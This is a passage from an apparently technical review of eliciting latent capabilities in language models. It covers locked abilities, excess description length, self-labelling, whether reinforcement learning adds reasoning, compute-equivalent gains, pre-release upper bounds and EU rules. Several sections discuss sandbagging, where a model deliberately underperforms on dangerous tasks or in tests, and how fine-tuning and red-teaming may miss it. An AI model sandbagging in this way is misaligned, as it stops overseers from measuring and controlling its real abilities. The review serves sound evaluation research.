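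Locked abilities may also be harder to recover than naturally latent ones, because locking trains a model to answer badly, whereas a model with a naturally latent ability may only need clearer instructions or a few examples. How the lock was made also matters. In an experiment with very small models that applied sequences of simple functions to digits, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. A model might also withhold an ability on purpose, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that abilities may be harder to elicit from such a model than from a password-locked one.

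These experiments therefore show that fine-tuning can recover an ability quickly, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much data a natural case would need.

### Counting what a model learns in bits

The amount of data is a crude measure because one example can be much more informative than another. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the information a model learns from its training data and can use on new examples.

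The unit is the bit. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, that answer costs −log₂ *p* bits. An answer with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits, one with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one the model is certain of costs nothing. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Before the model trains on an example, record how many bits the correct answer costs.
2. Train on that example, move to the next and repeat. The sum of the costs over all *n* examples is the description length of the training answers.
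3. Finish training, with further passes through the data if they help, and measure the average cost of an answer on new test examples.
4. Multiply that average by *n* and subtract it from the sum.

The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (total cost of the *n* training answers when first seen) − *n* × (average test cost after training).

The subtraction removes whatever the trained model still cannot predict. Random answers, for example, take as many bits to encode after training as before, so the expected EDL of training on them is zero even if the model memorises the training set.

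Two of the paper's toy models, applied here to the same task, show how elicitation and teaching differ. Suppose a task has 100 questions, each with eight possible answers, and training draws questions at random. One model already contains eight complete answer keys, which disagree on every question, but no indication of which key the task uses. The first training answer takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode and identifies the key. Every later answer takes zero bits, so the EDL stays at 3 bits.

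A second model starts with none of the answers and has to learn each one separately. After 100 random examples, it will have seen about 63 of the 100 questions. Its loss is 3 bits the first time it sees each question, for a total of about 190 bits. It still hasn't learned the other 37 answers, so its loss on 100 new examples would total about 110 bits. The EDL is the difference, about 79 bits with less rounding.

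| Training examples | EDL, knows eight keys (bits) | Per example | EDL, knows no answers (bits) | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.06 | 27 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 79 | 0.79 |
| 179 | 3 | 0.02 | 160 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 3 | 0.006 | 288 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

Both models end up answering almost every question correctly, but the first absorbed 3 bits and the second about 300. Donoway and colleagues associate elicitation with an EDL that is small relative to the improvement, and with an EDL per example that falls as the dataset grows. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, the EDL is large, and the EDL per example can rise at first because each new piece the model learns makes it better at the whole task. In this toy model, the EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per fact.

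In the table, EDL per example falls for both models from 179 examples onward, so a tester who tried only large datasets could mistake teaching for elicitation. Learning the answer format can cause a similar early drop, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer. EDL also depends on the training method. If a real network learns slowly, EDL will count the same information many times, whereas the toy model with eight keys learns it from a single exposure.

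In one experiment previewed from a companion study, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation. Fine-tuning on the target task then required roughly 10 to 100 times less information, and its pattern changed from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation. The experiment is a useful check because the researchers knew which skill they had added. Their framework covers only fine-tuning on supplied answers and would need more work to apply to reinforcement learning.

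### Training a model on its own labels

Fine-tuning normally supplies correct answers from outside, so it is hard to rule out that the model learned the ability from them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) avoided this problem by having a model label its own training data.

Suppose the task is to judge whether proposed solutions to maths problems are correct. The method starts by randomly labelling a few solutions, typically eight, as true or false. It then picks another solution and prompts the model for the label that best fits, given the labels so far. It also corrects contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true. It keeps a new label if the label improves the score of the whole set. Early on, it sometimes accepts a worse score, which helps it escape a bad start, and it can change earlier labels.

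The score is *U* = *αP* − *I*, where *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts contradictions, and *α* sets the weight of *P* relative to *I*. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could give every example the same label, which would make the labels easy to predict but useless. The last step is to fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

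The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 models on four kinds of judgement after fine-tuning on labels from three sources. The outside labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except for helpfulness, where they come from individual human annotators.

| Judgement | Outside labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | Model's own labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a maths solution correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
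| Is a claim true? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On the first three tasks, the same models were often no better than chance when simply asked. Since the fine-tuning data contained no correct answers, the knowledge behind the improvement must have come almost entirely from the original weights. The absence of correct answers is stronger evidence of elicitation than a small training set would be. It does not show what kind of knowledge the models had, and some of the improvement could be recall if, for instance, a public benchmark's answers were in the original training data.

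The comparison on helpfulness slightly favors the method. Each human training label came from one annotator, while each test label was the majority vote of four, so noise in the training labels may explain part of the difference. The blog-post task is better evidence that a model can have an ability its human supervisors lack, because people scored only 60% on it.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method had to fail. They created pairs of poems and preferred whichever one mentioned the sun, but told the model only to choose the better poem. It did no better than chance. A model can recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the task indicated that preference. A few outside labels could have supplied it, and they could be described either as teaching the model a preference or as eliciting its ability to spot a word.

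In a larger test, the researchers used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained a reward model, which scores replies, on those labels. They then used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model assigned these scores, so they are limited evidence of what real users would prefer.

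### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to maths or coding problems. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds reasoning ability or only makes the model more likely to solve problems it could already sometimes solve, an effect they call sharpening.

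Sharpening can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. In an invented example, a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1% before training. Afterwards it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate with one attempt per problem rises from 5.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model would solve only A.

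In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat the original models at maths, code and visual reasoning when each had one attempt per problem, but the originals caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points after 128 attempts. The originals could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved.

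Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school maths problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The original model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The coding results also suggest that the success was not luck, since a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

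The same study also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts, so by this measure distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, added ability.

Trained models stop solving some problems partly because training uses few attempts per problem. With eight attempts, a model that solves B 1% of the time would fail all eight 92% of the time, so training would rarely reinforce a correct solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that training is riskiest for problems the model can solve only occasionally.

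Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in the number of problems solved within many attempts can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated chance of success at least once in 256 attempts is already practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise this figure, but it can make solutions to other problems rarer. In their experiment, continuing training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised one-attempt success from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

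After the same kind of training, a model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the original had solved. Some of the new successes could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and might succeed in the next 256 attempts without any training. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and it then solved more problems within 256 attempts than the original model did on difficult benchmarks. Luck would affect both models, so it is a poor explanation for the improvement.

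Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a larger expansion. Many training methods compare attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing when every attempt fails. The team therefore gave the model a few teacher-written solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the success rate within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, but it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. Of 538 cases in which an original model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the trained model solved 226. It also failed in 38 cases that the original had solved.

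There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. For one model, the published percentages imply 53 unsolved problems, but the count is 86. The test settings may also have held back the original models. One of them, which its developer had already trained on long reasoning, solved only 15.2% of a standard maths set with one attempt per problem, while an older general-purpose model solved 49.8%. A limit on reply length could explain this, in which case some of the later gain might come from learning to answer within the limit.

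The evidence is also mixed on whether this training drew out an ability or added one. The original models' repeated failures suggest that it added one. But each round used only 20 teacher-written solutions, at most 60 in all, which is very few for teaching competition maths. The solutions also demonstrated checking one's work and trying several approaches, so they may have drawn out habits the models could already use. Either way, the training combined reinforcement learning with teaching, so the results don't show what reinforcement learning can add alone.

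Another suggestion is that sharpening comes from the training before reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model that had not yet trained on worked solutions, and its success rate rose whether it was allowed one attempt or 32. The proposed explanation is that models which have already seen solutions to the same questions have little left to discover. That cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, because their maths models also went straight from general pretraining to reinforcement learning. And 32 attempts may be too few to reveal the reversal, which in their tests sometimes appeared only after hundreds.

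The dispute was still open in November 2026. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied a model with one billion parameters at 13 points during reinforcement learning on school maths. They trained simple classifiers to detect arithmetic mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed, while the model's first-attempt success rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed how the model chose its final answers but did not change its reasoning.

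That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Bangera and Gupta tested only three kinds of arithmetic mistake, so other parts of the reasoning may have changed even though the signal for all three stayed steady. They also took their first measurement after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so they never examined the model before that training. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is only three more of the 128 problems.

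*What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, compares an original model with its trained version on 30 problems. Within 64 attempts, the original solved 20 and the trained model solved 19, none of them among the ten the original had missed. The team therefore cancelled a planned longer run, but it acknowledges that the test was small and that a different method, with more training steps and more varied tasks, might still add abilities. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), one such method, ProRL, expanded what models could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. The survey attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the original model already suited the task.

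Standard reinforcement learning seems mostly to make existing successes more frequent, but changing the choice of problems, the length of training or the help a model receives can sometimes enable it to solve new problems. Most of this evidence comes from maths and coding problems and from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so it may not apply to much longer training of larger models. For the models studied, a model's success over several hundred attempts before reinforcement learning is a useful predictor of what it will do reliably afterwards, although training can sometimes take it beyond what it solved in those attempts.

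## How far a test before release bounds later performance

A developer about to release a model wants to know how much better the same weights could perform a year later, once users have found better prompts and scaffolds. Testers cannot try scaffolds that don't exist yet, so they can either estimate future gains from past ones or argue that their own tests already draw out as much capability as any later user will.

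### Gains measured in training compute

A seven-point gain on a maths test may be a much bigger improvement than the same gain on a coding test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to put such gains on one scale. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score as much as a given technique does.

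Suppose each tenfold rise in training compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score, and a new prompt adds 7 points with no training. The prompt's gain is 10^0.7, or about 5, because multiplying training compute by 5 would also add about 7 points. In general, if a tenfold rise adds *s* points and a technique adds *d*, the technique's gain is 10^(*d*/*s*).

Training a checker on every step of a maths solution, instead of only on the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points. A model with about 200 times as much training compute scored 20 points higher, so the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

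Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, which often gave results for only a few model sizes. In those cases they could set only a lower limit on the gain. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a checker that chose among 100 solutions beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much compute, so the gain was more than 26. The table gives one example from each of their five categories.

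| Category | Example | Gain | One-time cost (% of training compute) | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1 | unchanged |
| Prompting | Worked examples that show the reasoning | over 9 on many tests | 0 | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches a tree of possible actions | over 10 on coding | 0 | 80 times |
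| Choice of solution | A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on maths | 0.05 | 200 times |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5 | unchanged |

Most of the gains that could be estimated were above 5, and many were above 20. Epoch AI's summary under the same title gives a typical range of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. Several of these techniques involve fine-tuning, so only people who can change the weights can use them.

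The measure has serious weaknesses, which the paper discusses at length. It depends heavily on *s*, the number of points that a tenfold rise in compute adds. In one comparison, a search agent beat the reason-and-act loop by 39 points on a set of questions. With *s* estimated at 15 from the only two models available, that gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. If *s* were 20, the multiple would be about 90.

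When extra training hardly improves a score, *s* is close to zero and the gain becomes very large, even for a modest technique. The gain has no meaningful value for some techniques, such as giving a language model a tool to run code, because no amount of training would let the model run code without one.

Other problems inflate the estimates. Researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique looks best. Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, so the extra compute improved performance less than it should have, and chain-of-thought prompting looked more valuable by comparison. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought when they used data from a different set of models.

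A gain measured at one scale may not apply at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats the gain from a better training method as a function *f*(*C*) of training compute *C*, so the better method needs only *C*/*f*(*C*) to match what the old one achieves with *C*. Gains from prompting can also depend on scale, since asking models to write out their reasoning helped large models and sometimes hurt small ones.

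### Why two fivefold gains need not make twenty-five

Multiplying two gains is the same as adding their points. In the worked example, two techniques that each add 7 points would together add 14, for a combined gain of 10^1.4, or about 25. This assumes that each technique still adds its full 7 points when the other is in use.

Suppose the test has 100 questions. A new prompt fixes seven of the model's wrong answers and a new tool also fixes seven, but four of these are the same questions. Together they fix ten, a gain of 10 percentage points. If both fixed the same seven questions, the combined gain would be 7 points.

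The combined gain from two methods can also exceed the product of their separate gains. Generating 100 solutions doesn't help if the system submits one at random, and a checker doesn't help if there is only one solution to submit. Each alone has a gain of 1, meaning no improvement, but together they had a gain of more than 26.

The estimated gain can vary greatly between benchmarks, as it did for Google's Minerva. Its developers fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers, then had it vote over many answers. Davidson and colleagues estimated that adding the vote raised the compute-equivalent gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8K, from 5 to 12 on a set of science questions, and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on MATH, a harder maths benchmark. They found some of these estimates implausibly high and suspected that scores do not rise by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

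AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, is another case. Its developers added six techniques one after another, and the share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. The fourth and fifth techniques account for most of the rise, though the other four might have shown larger gains if they had been added in a different order. All six together had a gain of about 6, no more than many single techniques in the survey.

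Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns usually diminish as techniques accumulate, but few studies report both the separate and the combined effects. Filling this gap by experiment would be expensive, because ten techniques can be switched on or off in 1,024 combinations, even for a single model and benchmark.

### Growth over time and the price of tokens

To forecast later gains, a developer would also need to know how quickly they accumulate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency about threefold a year. On the scale of the worked example, that is 4.8 points a year.

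The estimate is a weak basis for a forecast. Nearly all the enhancements with published data date from 2022 and 2023, so the trend covers a short period. The estimate also includes techniques such as synthetic training data, which developers mostly use to build the next model, so a released model will not necessarily improve threefold in a year.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more direct estimate for test-time compute. It compares the GPQA-Diamond performance of models trained with different amounts of compute. The best models in one group used about 111,300 tokens to reach 70%. Those trained with a tenth of the compute used 1.6 million, about 14 times as many.

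He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but his token counts give 1.16 (a factor of 14). Either figure fits an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 10 to 100 times more compute at test time. The increase in compute is probably less than 14-fold, because models trained with less compute are usually smaller and use less of it per token.

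If this rate held generally, testing a model with a fourteenth of the tokens its users will give it would be like testing one trained with a tenth of the compute. But extra tokens can substitute for training compute only while the score is still rising, and Ruiloba Portilla found that it eventually levels off in every period he examined. The gain per extra token also varies by task. Of two OpenAI models released together, the one with nine times as much training compute gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific coding test, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. His groups also combine models from different dates, so better training methods may explain part of the difference.

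### Forecasts for weak and strong elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted benchmark scores directly instead of estimating gains and adding them up. They made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation.

They first fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models at each release date. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of replies. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. To forecast a score, they extended the line to a future date and used the curve to convert the predicted rating.

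In a test on 38 existing models, the method's typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores from release dates alone. However, the test used question-and-answer and instruction-following benchmarks, not agent tasks, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, whereas the forecasts looked about a year ahead or more.

The weak-elicitation scores come from running 17 models in a simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The scaffold deleted the oldest messages when the context filled up. The strong-elicitation scores also include the best results from public leaderboards, where scaffolds often used more computation and knowledge of the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The comparison does not show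 what the best scaffold on release day would have scored, so it is unclear how much of this 29-point gap was gained after release.

The table gives the forecasts for January 2026 and the predicted date by which an agent would reach a high score. RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, uses its own scale, where 1 is the level of human experts. The only available RE-Bench results came from METR, which had spent little effort on elicitation.

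| Benchmark | Weak elicitation, January 2026 | Strong elicitation, January 2026 | High score expected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (security) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The weak forecast for SWE-bench Verified soon proved too low. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, scored about 67% with only a bash tool and about 74% in a fuller scaffold. The bash-only score was already 13 points above the weak forecast for January 2026. The two setups differed by about 7 points, whereas the forecasts had implied a gap of 33.

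Pimpale and colleagues also expected that models with weak elicitation would not reach 90% until January 2028. In 2026, two models solved more than 95% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro tasks in each of the three scaffolds tested. SWE-bench Pro is a different benchmark, but its tasks are similar enough to suggest that the 2028 date was much too late.

The strong forecast is harder to judge because some SWE-bench Verified solutions had leaked into training data.

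Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out reasoning models. They treated weak and strong elicitation as two separate curves. Developers then trained models to do by default much of what the better scaffolds had supplied, so the two curves converged.

### The argument that a test sets an upper bound

A test might bound later performance even if nobody can forecast the gains. In the notation used earlier, *S*(*W*, *c*) is the score of weights *W* under setup *c*, and *T* is the collection of setups that testers tried. Let *U* be the collection of setups that people will use after release. The test sets an upper bound if

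max *S*(*W*, *c*) over *U* ≤ max *S*(*W*, *c*) over *T*.

Three premises would support this claim: that the testers are at least as skilled and well funded as later users, that the methods they try are at least as good as any that come later, and that the deployment stays as it was during the test.

The premise about skill is plausible for some users but not for others. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a red team, a group that acts as attackers, with 100 full-time contractors. Such a team probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but it cannot substitute for the whole machine-learning research community.

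The number of people trying a model matters as well as their skill. If a method works once in 100,000 attempts, a small team will probably never see it work, but someone among a million users might, and could publish the method.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that someone could do with the public weights of its two gpt-oss models, but acknowledged that its estimate might be too low. Its scaffolds offered only basic browser or terminal tools, and it had not tried further pretraining on the documents about dangerous weapons that it had filtered out. It judged the added risk of release to be small partly because other open models were already comparable, an argument that does not require a tight upper bound on what the gpt-oss models could do.

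The premise about methods is the weakest because it concerns work that nobody has done yet. A month after GPT-5.4's release, a new harness raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2 by 7 points. Ruiloba Portilla cites a larger surprise, a tenfold compute-equivalent gain from training models to reason at length. A tester in 2023 who fine-tuned a model by every standard method might have missed this gain. An advance in training matters much less, though, for users who cannot change the weights.

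The deployment also changes in ways unrelated to research. A developer may connect the model to email, or a price cut may make a tenfold larger token budget affordable. Redwood Research calls a deployment "stationary" if the model and its environment stay fixed, and limits its main argument to that case.

Even if all three premises hold, a test is only a sample, and a run of failures cannot rule out a low success rate.

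### People who elicit and models that generalise

The three premises concern what people will do with a model. Redwood Research calls testing for this "human-bounding elicitation", and distinguishes it from "generalization-bounding elicitation", which is testing for what the model itself might do on inputs that were not in the test. A red team may match every human attacker and still miss a model that performs poorly in tests and well in deployment.

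Redwood Research lists several reasons why a model might perform below its ability. It might deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks, which is known as sandbagging. It might have picked up an aversion to harmful tasks, or it might imitate how a person would do the task even though it could do better.

One remedy for sandbagging is to test a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request. This training will probably remove a habit such as harm aversion if it appears across many tasks. Sandbagging is harder to remove if it is confined to a few important tasks that the training did not cover.

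Another remedy is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and measure its performance on held-out examples. The argument is that a model that would underperform in the test would also underperform in training, and the training would correct this.

Both parts can fail. Suppose testers have ten dangerous tasks and put five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model sandbags only on collusion (secretly cooperating with another AI system), and that task is in the test set, the training never corrects the sandbagging.

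Training also cannot correct poor performance that graders cannot recognise, and human demonstrations may be worse than the model's best strategy. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so teaching them to work like people might make them worse. Similarly, when Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a weaker model's answers, they often recovered only part of the hidden ability.

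When Redwood Research published this analysis, it thought that models were barely capable of the reasoning that targeted sandbagging requires. Evaluators have to reassess this for each new model, because a model that sandbags during a test could perform better after release even with the same scaffold and token budget. A larger red team with better tools gives a more reliable bound on what people could later get from the model, but it doesn't rule out the model behaving differently once the test is over.

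### Margins and repeated tests

If a test cannot guarantee an upper bound, a developer can act before the score reaches the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer and cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. Suppose a score of 50% would be dangerous, and a tenfold rise in training compute adds 10 points. Allowing for later gains equivalent to a fivefold rise in compute means acting at 43%, and allowing for a thirtyfold rise means acting at about 35%. Allowing for a gap as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would mean acting at 21%. A margin that covers the worst case would also restrict many models that never become dangerous.

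Regular retesting allows a smaller margin. If gains do accumulate threefold a year, they grow by a factor of about 1.7 in six months, so a developer that retests that often could set aside 2.4 points for new methods in this example. It would still need a further allowance for whatever the first test missed through weak elicitation, and retesting with the same weak methods would not reduce that allowance.

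Redwood Research recommends treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods improve. The red team can then use the same published methods as everyone else. This works only if the developer keeps the weights on its own secure servers, where it can restrict the model after a bad result. A developer cannot recall downloaded weights, so the margin for an open model has to cover its whole useful life.

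Testing at several token budgets shows whether a model's score is still rising as the budget grows. Testing in several scaffolds is also useful because performance can vary between them. *DCAS* (2026) fine-tuned models for command-line work and found that each did worse in at least one scaffold it had not trained with. A test in only one scaffold could therefore miss an ability if the scaffold is unfamiliar to the model, or make the model look more adaptable than it is if the scaffold is familiar.

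A retest also needs tasks that the model has not already mastered, because a model that scored 99% last year has almost no room to show a later gain. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one whose scores no longer separate models of different ability. It proposes estimating a model's ability by comparing transcripts of its runs with transcripts from models whose ability is already known. Testers could apply the same idea to one model in an old and a new scaffold, although that would be a new use of the method.

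### Is the gap growing?

People who follow AI development disagree about whether models now have more unused ability, often called an elicitation overhang, than they used to. If the overhang is growing, old measurements of the gap between pre-release test results and later performance would understate the gap for newer models, and margins based on them would be too small.

The main reason to think the gap has shrunk is that developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on large numbers of coding and agent tasks. This training teaches them to plan, use tools and correct mistakes without elaborate instructions. The narrowing gap on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with this explanation.

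*TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose and plan machine-learning experiments. A heavier scaffold increased Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency in using research compute by a factor of 1.38 (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18) and raised total cost by 53%. The estimated gain equals about 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate, but the interval includes no improvement.

However, training may not give a model everything a scaffold provides. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, researchers trained models to reproduce the results of scaffolded models. The trained models performed worse than scaffolded models of the same size. Larger models, longer written reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it.

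Reinforcement learning also works best when a program can check the result. It is much harder to check automatically whether an agent ran a shop well over several months, and developers have put less effort into such tasks than into coding. Poor results on these tasks may partly reflect weak scaffolds and little relevant training. One cautious upper estimate of how well a model could do on them is how well it does on the tasks it was trained for. This is reasonable if the untrained tasks are at least as hard for the model, but the estimate could be too low if the model is unusually good at something no one has trained or tested.

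Developers release new flagship models every few months, so researchers rarely spend long on an old one, but thousands of them spent years finding uses for BERT, a language model from 2018. If today's models show fewer gains after release, the reason may only be that nobody looked for them. Missing these gains often matters little, because a newer model soon does better. It would matter a great deal if developers stopped training new models, since researchers would then turn to the existing ones.

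On coding tasks, the gap that scaffolds create between performance in tests before release and later performance has narrowed. The gap due to token budgets has probably widened, since AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. On tasks that are hard to check, there are no good measurements of whether the gap has narrowed or widened. Every measured gap is only a lower limit on how much ability is latent.

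### What the European rules require

The most detailed public rules on elicitation are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, with the Commission due to start enforcing them a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may also shape expectations for frontier developers outside Europe.

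The Code calls for elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Its examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting test-time compute, scaffolding and tools. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model. They must also match the expected conditions of use, including the scaffolds and tools that the developer plans to offer or knows people already use with similar models.

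These requirements closely match the premise about skilled and well-funded testers. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. It also calls for enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and for engineers who can find software bugs and refusals that would lower the score.

For methods that do not exist yet, the Code relies on a safety margin. The margin must take into account possible improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation during it, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. The Code gives no figure and requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk. A developer therefore has to justify its own number with the kind of evidence discussed above, which supports margins from a few points to nearly 30.

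The Code deals with changes in deployment through monitoring and retesting. Developers have to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that may depend on time, user access or the amount of test-time compute. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if there is good reason to think the model's safety case no longer holds. Such reasons include new tools, more test-time compute, new ways of building the model into products, and better evaluation methods. If the developer makes a change that triggers an update, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

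For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The exemption for unchanged capabilities could cause trouble because a new public scaffold can improve what users get from the same weights, and a developer that does not retest may not notice. The duty to monitor a model after release reduces this risk, but only if the developer looks for better scaffolds as well as harmful incidents.

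Published reports show only part of what developers do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reports of eight developers with the Code's elicitation requirements. It records flexible token limits in some security tests, and results for five attempts per task in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would still fail all five about 95% of the time.

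## What a model takes itself to be able to do

The gains described so far came from people changing a model's setup. But an agent also makes choices that affect its score, such as whether to attempt a task, which tools to use and when to stop. An agent that gives up with half its budget unused may not show an ability it has, even in a good setup.

These choices depend on the options the agent recognises. An open option is a course of action that the agent could carry out in its present setup. A represented option is one that the agent includes in its own model of its situation, with some estimate of its value. The two sets can differ, since an agent may overlook a tool it has or try to use one it lacks.

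### Stated, acted-on and encoded expectations

Suppose an agent has a tool for running code but never uses it. A researcher could ask the model how likely running code is to help. The answer, a stated expectation, shows that the model can assess the option once someone mentions it, but the model might never have considered the tool without the question.

An agent's choices are evidence of the expectations it acts on. If it runs code unprompted, it probably represented that option, although training may only have given it a habit of calling tools. If it doesn't run code, the reason is harder to tell, because it may have overlooked the tool, expected little from it or judged that it wasn't worth the effort.

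Researchers can also look for expectations encoded in a model's internal activity. They record the activity as the model processes a question, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from that activity, such as whether the model will fail. An accurate probe shows that the activity contains the relevant information, but that information may not affect what the model does.

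### Predictions of success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They switched off private reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before making its prediction. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested overestimated its success rate.

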